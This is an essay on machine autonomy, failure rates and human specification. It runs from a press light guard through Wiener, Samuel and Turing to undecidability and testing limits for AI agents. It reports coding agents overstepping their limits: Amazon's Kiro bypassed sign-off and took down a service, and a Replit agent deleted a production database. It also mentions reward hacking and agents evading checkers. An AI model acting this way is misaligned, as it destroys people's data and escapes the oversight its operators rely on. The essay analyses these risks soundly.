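# Machine autonomy, failure risk and human specification

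## What separates an automatic machine from an autonomous one?

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a machine decides and acts without a person's involvement. Factories have long depended on automatic machines, whose makers set in advance how the machine responds to every input it was designed for. Since about 2023, companies have also put growing effort into AI agents, which are programs in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reacts to the results. Nobody lists an agent's intermediate steps beforehand. It is an open question whether this freedom makes machines fail more often or more harmfully, and how many of the failures begin with people asking for the wrong thing.

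The light guard fitted to some power presses is an example of an automatic machine. A power press shapes metal with a heavy moving slide, and the guard casts a curtain of light between the worker and the slide. When a hand breaks the light, the guard disengages the clutch and applies the brake. *Reliability of Presence Sensing Devices* (1981), a Boeing study for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), treats the guard as a simple switch whose output is either on or off.

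The other machine is an AI agent that an engineer has told to fix a bug in a company's software. It may read the error log, search the code, edit a file and run the tests, and its next step depends on the test results. Its makers did not specify this sequence in advance, and the agent may take different steps if it attempts the same bug again.

The Defense Science Board, a US military advisory body, distinguished automated from autonomous systems by the rules they follow in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). An automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation, while an autonomous system must be able to compose courses of action and choose among them to achieve a goal. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, likewise describes automation as largely a matter of foreseeing every eventuality when programming the machine.

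Other definitions depend only on whether a person takes part. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By that measure alone, the press guard would score high, because it stops the press without consulting anyone. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) make the same point about a thermostat in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, where they argue that even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough.

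A better measure is how much a machine decides and does between one point of human involvement and the next. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this measure, coding 695 incidents as low or high autonomy according to whether the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. The guard acts alone but decides very little, because its makers chose its response years earlier, while the agent decides a great deal for itself. The two machines differ in kind because the agent uses open-ended reasoning, meaning computation in which it works out its own intermediate steps towards a goal. Autonomy, however, is a matter of degree, and a reasoning machine can have very little of it if a person approves every step.

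### Autonomy, capability, complexity and authority

Capability is how well a machine performs a task. Feng and colleagues point out that even a highly capable agent acts with low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Bradshaw and colleagues describe two mistakes people make in deciding how much freedom to give a machine. One is under-reliance, as when NASA distrusted the advanced functions of its early Mars rovers and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. The other is over-trust, which means giving a machine more freedom than its competence supports.

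Most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but usage data suggest that autonomy and capability change separately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas a pure effect of capability should have produced jumps. Anthropic acknowledges that working time is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, but the approval figures suggest the same conclusion.

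Complexity is the number of parts in a machine and of the interactions between them. NIOSH describes a press as five linked subsystems, from the motor to the retrieval of the finished piece, working in a defined sequence. Adding subsystems makes the press more complex but doesn't give it more decisions to make. Similarly, a language model has the same number of parameters whether a person checks its every step or it runs unattended.

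Authority is what a machine can reach and change. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) separates autonomy from a closely related property it calls efficacy. It contrasts a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. The same underlying model can have low or high efficacy, depending on its tools and surroundings. An agent may also have wide autonomy but hardly any authority. Feng and colleagues imagine one that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator.

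In companies, an employee who can do a job may still need approval to do it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction between ability and permission to AI agents at ExxonMobil, and adds a test of whether an action can be undone. A coding agent's changes to a source-code repository can be undone, unlike commands to an industrial chemical process.

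Autonomy and potential harm are only loosely related in Anthropic's data. The company had its Claude model score almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for the harm that could follow if the action went wrong (Anthropic calls this score "risk"). Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for harm. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 and 3.6. These scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations, so the order of the scores is more reliable than their exact values.

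The press guard and the coding agent differ in all four properties, so if the agent does more harm, its autonomy is only one possible reason.

Some definitions also include safety. The European Union's new machinery rules define autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode that ensures all essential safety functions without an operator's constant interaction. The German research institute bidt objects, in its entry *autonomous systems*, that a machine that lost one of these functions would no longer count as autonomous, when it should only count as unsafe. Under such a definition, nobody could ask whether autonomous machines are safe, because the definition excludes unsafe ones.

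### Failure, rate and severity

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required" in the entry *failure* (2015) of its vocabulary Electropedia. "Required" can mean required by the written specification or, more widely, needed by people. One of the definitions collected in *Failure (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, ties failure to the written specification, so under it a machine that follows a bad specification perfectly has not failed. NIOSH similarly classed eight of the thirteen routes to injury it listed at a guarded press as involving no system failure. To count how many failures begin with people, we need the wider sense, because the narrower one leaves out bad specifications.

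Engineers also sort failures by cause. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* describes the scheme used in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, as when the contacts of the guard's relay wear out, and nobody can predict when it will happen. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation or operation. The mistake can go unnoticed until some condition triggers a failure. The failure then recurs whenever that condition returns, until someone corrects the mistake. According to a technical report quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, systematic failures have a probability of 1 once their conditions hold.

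An AI agent fits this scheme awkwardly. Its failures are systematic in origin, because software does not wear out, but the same instruction can lead it to make a sound repair on one attempt and delete a file on the next.

The failure rate is how often a machine fails per hour, per demand or per task. The guard's failures are naturally counted per demand, meaning each time a hand breaks the light, and the agent's are counted per task. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that manufacturers mostly report random hardware failures, while users also experience systematic failures and often see higher rates. IEC 61508 bases its safety integrity levels on limits on the rate of dangerous failure.

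Severity is how much harm each failure does. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A machine can therefore fail less often and still carry more risk. In an invented example, a company makes 10,000 routine changes to its software. A fixed script fails on 100 of them, and each failure takes an hour to repair, for a total of 100 hours. An AI agent fails on only 20. Nineteen of those take an hour each to repair, but in the twentieth the agent deletes a customer database that takes 2,000 hours to rebuild. The agent's failures take 2,019 hours to repair in total, about twenty times as long as the script's.

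The result depends entirely on the one bad failure, since the agent would do better than the script if the deletion lost the company less than 81 hours. Testing would probably miss the deletion. A trial of 500 changes would on average show five failures by the script and one by the agent, with about a 95% chance of no deletion, so the company would conclude that the agent was safer.

### Three classes of fault

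A specification is what people say the machine should and should not do, whether in requirements, instructions, rules or a training objective. Faults fall into three classes.

In a specification fault, the stated goal, requirement or instruction is wrong, missing or ambiguous. The press guard supplies a real one. The light curtain must stand far enough from the slide for the press to stop before a hand arrives, and the US workplace regulator, in OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, gives the rule for the minimum distance:

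safety distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time of the press

The constant is an assumed hand speed of about 1.6 metres per second. For a press that stops in 0.2 seconds, the rule gives a distance of 12.6 inches, or 32 centimetres. NIOSH cited German measurements from 1936 in which hands moving small objects reached 2.5 metres per second, and later British and French tests with maximum speeds of 4.1 to 4.5 metres per second. At 4.1 metres per second, a hand covers the 32 centimetres in less than 0.08 seconds, while the slide is still moving. OSHA also publishes a fuller formula that adds allowances for response times and for how far a hand penetrates the curtain before the device detects it, but it assumes the same hand speed. A guard at the minimum distance can therefore work as specified and still fail to protect a fast hand.

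In a deployment fault, people give the machine unsuitable permissions, tools, tests or surroundings. An installer might leave a gap that lets a worker reach around the light curtain. Similarly, a coding agent might have access it should not have. In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. According to Wang and colleagues, it bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

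In a behaviour fault, the machine departs from an adequate specification. For example, the guard's output relay can fail, so that no stop command reaches the press when a hand interrupts the light. NIOSH found this weakness in every device it analysed. Wang and colleagues report that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes.

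A real incident can involve more than one class of fault. TechTarget reported that Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access, which would make it purely a deployment fault. But Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, citing the Financial Times, says the agent reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". If the agent's instructions ruled that out, there was also a behaviour fault. If they did not mention it, they were arguably incomplete, which is a specification fault.

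Amazon also has an interest in how its failures are classified. Fortune (2026) relays press reports that an internal document first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" and that the reference disappeared before a meeting on the subject. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. Anyone counting failures by cause has to decide how to classify disputed incidents like these and whose account to accept.

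### Riskier than what?

Calling an autonomous machine riskier implies a comparison, either with a simpler machine or with the person it replaces. Suppose the invented company's engineers make the same 10,000 changes by hand and fail on 200, and two of those failures each destroy a database. Their failures total 4,198 hours, against 2,019 for the agent and 100 for the script. The agent is then far riskier than the script but less than half as risky as the engineers.

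A fixed script can make only the changes its author foresaw, so comparing it with an autonomous machine is fair only for those changes. The script can't fix an unfamiliar bug, so a person has to, and the comparison should then count that person's errors with the script's.

Engadget reports that Amazon calls the involvement of AI tools in the Kiro outage a "coincidence", implying that an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage. That may well be true, but the relative risk depends on how often engineers and agents with such access delete a live environment.

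Automating a task changes the work of the people around it. Bradshaw and colleagues call it a myth that a machine can simply take a person's place and leave everything else as it was. An engineer who used to write changes now reviews the agent's, and Wang and colleagues point to earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the intended scrutiny. The fair comparison is between the engineer working alone and the agent together with the person assigned to check it.

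## Can a machine err in a way its makers did not put into it?

The debate over whether a machine can do anything of its own is older than the general-purpose computer. In the early 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She did not deny that its results could be unexpected. She allowed that somebody could invent an arbitrary mathematical law, set the Engine to work on it and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining.

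In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) addressed the related claim that machines cannot make mistakes, which he thought confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output has a meaning that is false, which can happen even when every part works perfectly. For example, a machine that generalizes from the cases it has observed will inevitably reach some wrong conclusions. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing notes that most English children reason this way when they decide that everybody speaks English.

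A press guard with a broken relay makes an error of functioning. If a coding agent traces a bug to the wrong file while its computer is running exactly as built, that is an error of conclusion. Both are behaviour faults if the instructions were adequate.

Turing also answered Lovelace directly. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because his calculations of what to expect from them were hurried and slipshod. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) calls this reply "a bit quick", partly because "surprise" is ambiguous. The criticism is fair, since more careful calculation would have removed the surprise. Turing's paper has a better example. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict new ones. Turing himself could have predicted them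 by working slowly through the program. Whether someone can foresee an output therefore depends on what they know and how much time they have.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener (1949), in *The Machine Age*, set out an early version of his warning about machines. The New York Times had commissioned the essay but never ran it, and a scholar found it in MIT's archives in 2012. Vice reproduces a passage in which Wiener wrote that, if machines learn from experience, "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes another line, in which he predicts that machines will do what people ask for even when people ought to have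 asked for something else. Defiance would be a behaviour fault, while literal obedience to a bad request exposes a specification fault, but Wiener moved between the two without separating them.

Wiener (1960) gave the full argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May. His thesis was that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and his evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). He began the paper by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which many took to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

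The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move, using fixed weights for features such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also goes back over past games, works out which weights would have best separated wins from losses, and uses those weights from then on. Suppose the program starts with 10 points for each piece won and 1 point for each square of mobility. A move that wins a piece but loses four squares of mobility scores 10 − 4 = 6, and beats a move that wins nothing but gains three squares, which scores 3. After reviewing past games, the program changes the weights to 5 and 2. The first move now scores 5 − 8 = −3 and the second scores 6, so the program, following a policy nobody chose, leaves the piece alone.

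Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, game-playing programs were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, and had therefore escaped their maker's "completely effective control".

Playing checkers well is not dangerous, but Wiener argued that a machine can do harm if it acts before people understand its behaviour. He conceded that people may in principle be able to understand every element of any machine's behaviour sooner or later. However, they may not manage it before the machine acts, or even within generations. Their criticism can then come too late, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake.

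To stop a machine, an operator needs an off switch and enough information about what the machine is doing to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because the body no longer senses its own position. He concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

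He gave two examples. A machine that learns to direct a nuclear war cannot train on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It has to train on a war game, and if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, it may win on points and sacrifice national survival. In the other example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him.

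Both examples are specification faults, since each machine pursues exactly the goal that people gave it. Only the war machine needs to learn. The bottle factory's failure doesn't depend on great speed either, because an owner who looked into the warehouse once a month would have seen the problem in time. The factory's autonomy ruins him, because it runs for months unchecked.

Human intervention doesn't always improve matters, contrary to another of Wiener's assumptions. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, imagines computer-driven cars that greatly reduce road deaths but have far more accidents whenever a person overrides them. In that case, there is a good argument for not letting people intervene at all.

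### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with the lesson Wiener drew from it. As Moor describes it, the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula. It sometimes played against itself, adjusting the weights and trying out new terms from a stockpile. Samuel could not have listed the right moves in advance. He calculated that exploring every path through the game would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three billion moves a second. The program played poorly at first but later beat a human champion.

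Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. The machine can do none of this until someone has told it how. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

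This argument also covers learning. Nobody chose the weights of 5 and 2 in the example above, but the programmer chose the factors to weigh, the rule for adjusting the weights and the aim of winning. Given the same games, these choices produce the same weights every time. Learning adds a step between the programmer and the move without adding a new source of aims. The same is true if a program also revises its rules for learning.

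Wiener's own later definition of learning fits this account. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he says that a system learns if it changes how it turns inputs into outputs to do better by some criterion. In the checkers program, that criterion is winning, and Samuel supplied it. Turing had already dealt with the apparent paradox of a machine that changes its own rules. He explained that only minor, temporary rules change, and that the rules describing how the machine responds to any possible history stay fixed.

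Samuel's reply also refutes Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. The checkers program can't be defiant in the way a slave can because, unlike a slave, it has no wishes of its own before someone gives it an order.

The refutation is weaker as an argument that machines are safe. Even without a will, a machine can pursue a subsidiary aim that defeats the aim it came from, as when the war machine gives up the country to win the game. If press reports are right, Amazon's coding agent Kiro went from fixing a bug to deleting a live environment in the same way.

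Samuel's exception for malfunctions covers only errors of functioning. Suppose a checkers program learns from a run of weak opponents that a careless opening wins, and then loses to a strong player. Its makers put in the learning method and perhaps chose the opponents, but they did not put in the false conclusion. Saying that they did assumes that people who write a set of rules already have in mind everything that follows from them. Turing had called this assumption a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. He said that it is useful in many circumstances, but that people too easily forget it is false.

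Samuel also overstated the need to choose between magic and a mechanical human will. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* rejects the idea that true autonomy requires a beginning independent of earlier norms, since people do not start from scratch either. A pupil who misapplies a teacher's rule makes their own mistake, and a machine can do so in the same modest sense. Modern training has produced reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task its designers intended, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns an aim that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere.

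Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he commented on a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had said that machines were dangerous because they embodied human "stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had an independent will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, said in one draft that this conclusion was still valid, but described Wiener's later concern with automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified. Few machines in the two decades Samuel's verdict covered went on learning once they were in use, so it is weak evidence against a warning about machines that do.

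Wiener continued to blame people. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was such a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

### Three meanings of "traceable to people"

Much of the disagreement arises because calling a failure "traceable to people" is ambiguous. It can mean that a human choice caused the failure, that a person could have foreseen it, or that someone is responsible for it.

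If the question is about causes, Samuel's argument is very hard to refute. Some human choice lies behind every machine failure, including the malfunctions he set aside, because somebody selected the relay that wore out and decided how often to replace it. But a test that counts any such choice as a cause traces every failure of both the press guard and the coding agent to people, so it cannot show which machine is riskier or what anyone should change. A count of AI agent failures by cause therefore needs a narrower test.

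Wiener's argument is strongest on what a machine's makers can foresee. The press guard's failure to stop for a fast hand was foreseeable in detail because faster hand speeds were already on record. A checkers programmer can foresee that the program will misjudge some positions, but not which ones. Turing expected the same of learning machines in general. He wrote that their teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict their behaviour to some extent. Likewise, an engineer can know that an agent with access to a live system might delete something important without knowing which task will lead to it or when.

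That kind of general foresight is often enough to act on. The engineer can keep a backup or withhold permission to delete without predicting which command will destroy a database. Wiener's argument is therefore most worrying where people cannot foresee even the kind of harm, or where the harm is irreversible and no safeguard covers every case.

Being responsible for a failure is also different from causing it. A designer may cause a failure that nobody could have predicted and deserve no blame for it, and a supervisor who ignores an alarm may be to blame for a failure that somebody else caused.

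### Who answers for a learning machine?

The operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does as long as it behaves as its manual describes. If the brakes fail without warning, people hold the manufacturer responsible instead, because the operator had no control over the outcome. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, even in principle, predict what such a machine will do, so it would be wrong to hold either of them morally responsible or liable. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can properly be held responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what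 a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

Matthias draws a conclusion about responsibility from Wiener's point about foresight. This inference is open to doubt because it assumes that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have predicted, when they are also responsible for the risks they choose to take. A company that knows an agent is unpredictable and still gives it the power to delete its customers' data can fairly be blamed for that decision.

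Moor had supplied the basis for this reply 25 years earlier. He wrote that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible, so people have a continuing duty to ask how anyone has shown that a computer is competent at a given task and why it is better to use a computer than a person for it. Some philosophers now go further and argue that when AI causes harm, there are many responsible people rather than a responsibility gap, since developers, operators and managers may all share responsibility.

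The reply does not close the gap completely. A company might test an agent thoroughly, limit its access, keep backups and still cause a harm that no reasonable person would have guarded against. Nobody would deserve blame, although the law could still make the company pay, as it sometimes does for defective products. Matthias treated moral responsibility and liability together, and his argument is weaker for liability.

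The opposite mistake is to blame a machine for a choice that people made. Moor describes a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

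## Why might open-ended computation be harder to make safe?

Wiener worried that people would not understand a learning machine before it acted. Engineers usually gain that understanding by testing, and they can test a small enough machine in every case. Suppose a press guard's controller has three inputs that are each on or off (a hand in the light, the slide coming down, the reset button pressed) and four internal states, such as ready and stopped. The inputs combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and each combination can occur in any of the four states, which makes 32 cases. An engineer can check them all in a morning and will then know how the guard responds to everything it can sense, as long as no part has worn out.

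A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can test them all. A coding agent also reads error messages and files that don't exist yet when its makers test it.

Engineers can't test every load on a bridge, but a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software, by contrast, fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when a measurable stress becomes too great. A program that handles one input correctly may therefore fail on a similar one. This is equally true of long conventional programs and language models.

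### Machines with a memory

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster showed how quickly memory makes a machine hard to work out from the outside. In *Understanding Understanding* (2003), he calls a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that changes as it runs, so its output also depends on its past.

A list of four outputs completely describes a trivial machine with four possible inputs and four possible outputs. There are 4⁴ = 256 such lists, and four trials reveal which one the machine follows. If the machine instead has four internal states, it needs an output and a next state for each of the 16 combinations of input and state. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways to choose the outputs and as many ways to choose the next states, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible transition tables. A computer that checked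 one table every microsecond would need about 585,000 years to check them all.

Von Foerster recalled that his colleague W. Ross Ashby built a machine of this size and asked some graduate students to find out how it worked, and that they were still filling in tables at six the next morning.

The count overstates their difficulty, because each output they observed ruled out many tables at once. Anyone who had Ashby's design could have checked the machine in 16 steps. Memory alone doesn't make a machine autonomous. The press guard with four states is non-trivial by von Foerster's definition, but its makers fixed every response. The main difficulty arises when people have to infer a machine's rules from its behaviour. The developers of a language model can read all its parameters, but there are billions of them and nobody wrote them as rules, so in practice the developers also learn about the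 model largely by watching what it does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A checker could try to prove that a program is safe by reading its code instead of running it. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no checker can do this for every program. The basic result concerns the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

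Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to any question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Pérez-Acle (2026) illustrates the connection with safety in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, using the example of a program that must never open a certain safe. The program searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. In one version, it looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, so proving it safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps reveals no violation, but this doesn't prove that it will never open the safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) had applied similar reasoning to whether an AI system would harm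 people in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the engineer did by checking the guard's 32 cases. A checker can also accept only programs that it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. The Linux component that vets small extensions to the core of the operating system works this way. Another approach requires each program's author to supply a proof, which is much easier to check than to find. A limit on running time also makes the question answerable, although in the worst case the checker needs about as long as the program itself. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) similarly concludes that any fixed verifier that makes no false certifications will fail to certify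 some compliant cases once they are complex enough, but that proofs of individual cases remain possible.

It is also unclear how often the impossibility matters. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% opened the safe, and a test run of 128 steps caught every violation among the programs whose behaviour the study could settle. Pérez-Acle also generated programs designed to defeat particular checkers. Each of the seven faster checkers was wrong about every program designed to defeat it, and only the checker that ran each program for the full time allowed was always right. Random programs are a poor model of an agent's code, so these figures are weak evidence about agents in use. But an agent whose training rewarded it for getting past a checker might come to resemble the programs designed to defeat checkers more than the random ones.

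In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that agents are harder to make safe because they run in a loop. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and always finishes. If its inputs are L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ of them. An agent runs the network repeatedly until some condition is met, which might never happen. Capping the number of steps guarantees that the agent will stop, but checking every case would still take far too long. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to prove an arbitrary finished system safe.

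For an engineer's coding agent, the greater obstacle is probably the need for an exact statement to prove. "Never open the safe" is exact if opening the safe is a marked operation in the code, but "Don't delete anything the company needs" is not. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Even a perfect proof can therefore leave a fault in the specification.

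None of these results bears on how often a machine fails. They limit what people can certify about it in advance.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent's task can take many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. A script with 100 equally unreliable commands would do no better, but its author can run it again and repair whichever command failed, while the agent may take different steps on the next run.

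If the agent catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one is about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect, so an agent's ability to recover matters as much as its accuracy.

Correcting nine in ten errors is a generous assumption for a model working unaided. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of three older models in which the strongest corrected 16.7% of its own errors and a weaker one 26.8%. At those rates, the 100-step task would succeed only 43% to 48% of the time. The same review found better results when correction relied on an outside check. That fits a benchmark cited in *ReflectPO* (2026), in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones. A coding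 agent can use a good set of tests as an outside check after every edit, but an agent writing a market forecast has no such check.

The steps aren't independent either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early slip, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in the agent's working material. The agent treats it as correct in later steps, so the result can be consistent but wrong. In repeated runs reviewed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a tool call that strayed from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-point increase in the likelihood that the next call would stray too.

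Dependence between errors can also make an agent succeed more often than the simple formula predicts. For example, an agent might misunderstand one in ten of its 100-step tasks, get every step of those tasks wrong, and make no other errors. It would get 90% of steps right and complete 90% of tasks. If each step instead had an independent 10% chance of error, the agent would complete about 3 tasks in 100,000.

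Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so a 50% chance would become 25%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since abandoned the idea because later analyses found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. According to the paper, this fall may come only from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of steps in hard tasks and 0.1% in easy ones, and gets equal numbers of each. Its average failure rate starts at about 2.6% per step. After 100 steps it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and its failure rate on the remaining tasks is about 0.13% per step, even though the rate for each kind of task has not changed.

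### How long would testing take?

For some machines, even a very low failure rate is too high. In civil aviation, the best-known target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion hours of operation. Even if a system just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, testers must run the system for so long that, if its rate were exactly 10⁻⁹, it would have only a 1% chance of getting through without a failure:

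e^(−10⁻⁹ × t) = 0.01

t = ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

The test would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, with one copy of the system. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take more than 52 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used similar calculations at NASA to argue that testing cannot establish reliability at this level. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement does not help much either, because the most frequent bugs appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. For one experimental program, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

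Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe about a system after it has run without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the system and sees it run perfectly for 1,000 hours should give it only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. To justify an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first have seen the system run for a billion hours without failure.

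Redundancy is the usual way to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that each fail once in a million inputs and vote on every output. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹², or roughly once in 93 million hours at one input per second. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program received a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Having one language model check another may run into the same problem, especially if the checker is a copy.

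All of this work concerned conventional software, so it can't by itself show that open-ended reasoning is more dangerous. But with reasoning machines, engineers lose some of the other evidence they rely on. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs and small changes to trusted ones, whereas an agent's developer may replace the whole underlying model at once. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with testing as only one step.

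Most agents don't need to be as safe as an airliner's controls. To show with 99% confidence that an agent does serious damage on fewer than one task in 1,000, a company needs about 4,600 representative tasks in a row without serious damage, which it can run in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but wrote that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and whether it recognises every failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. Butler and Finelli had allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time.

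### Accidents in complex systems

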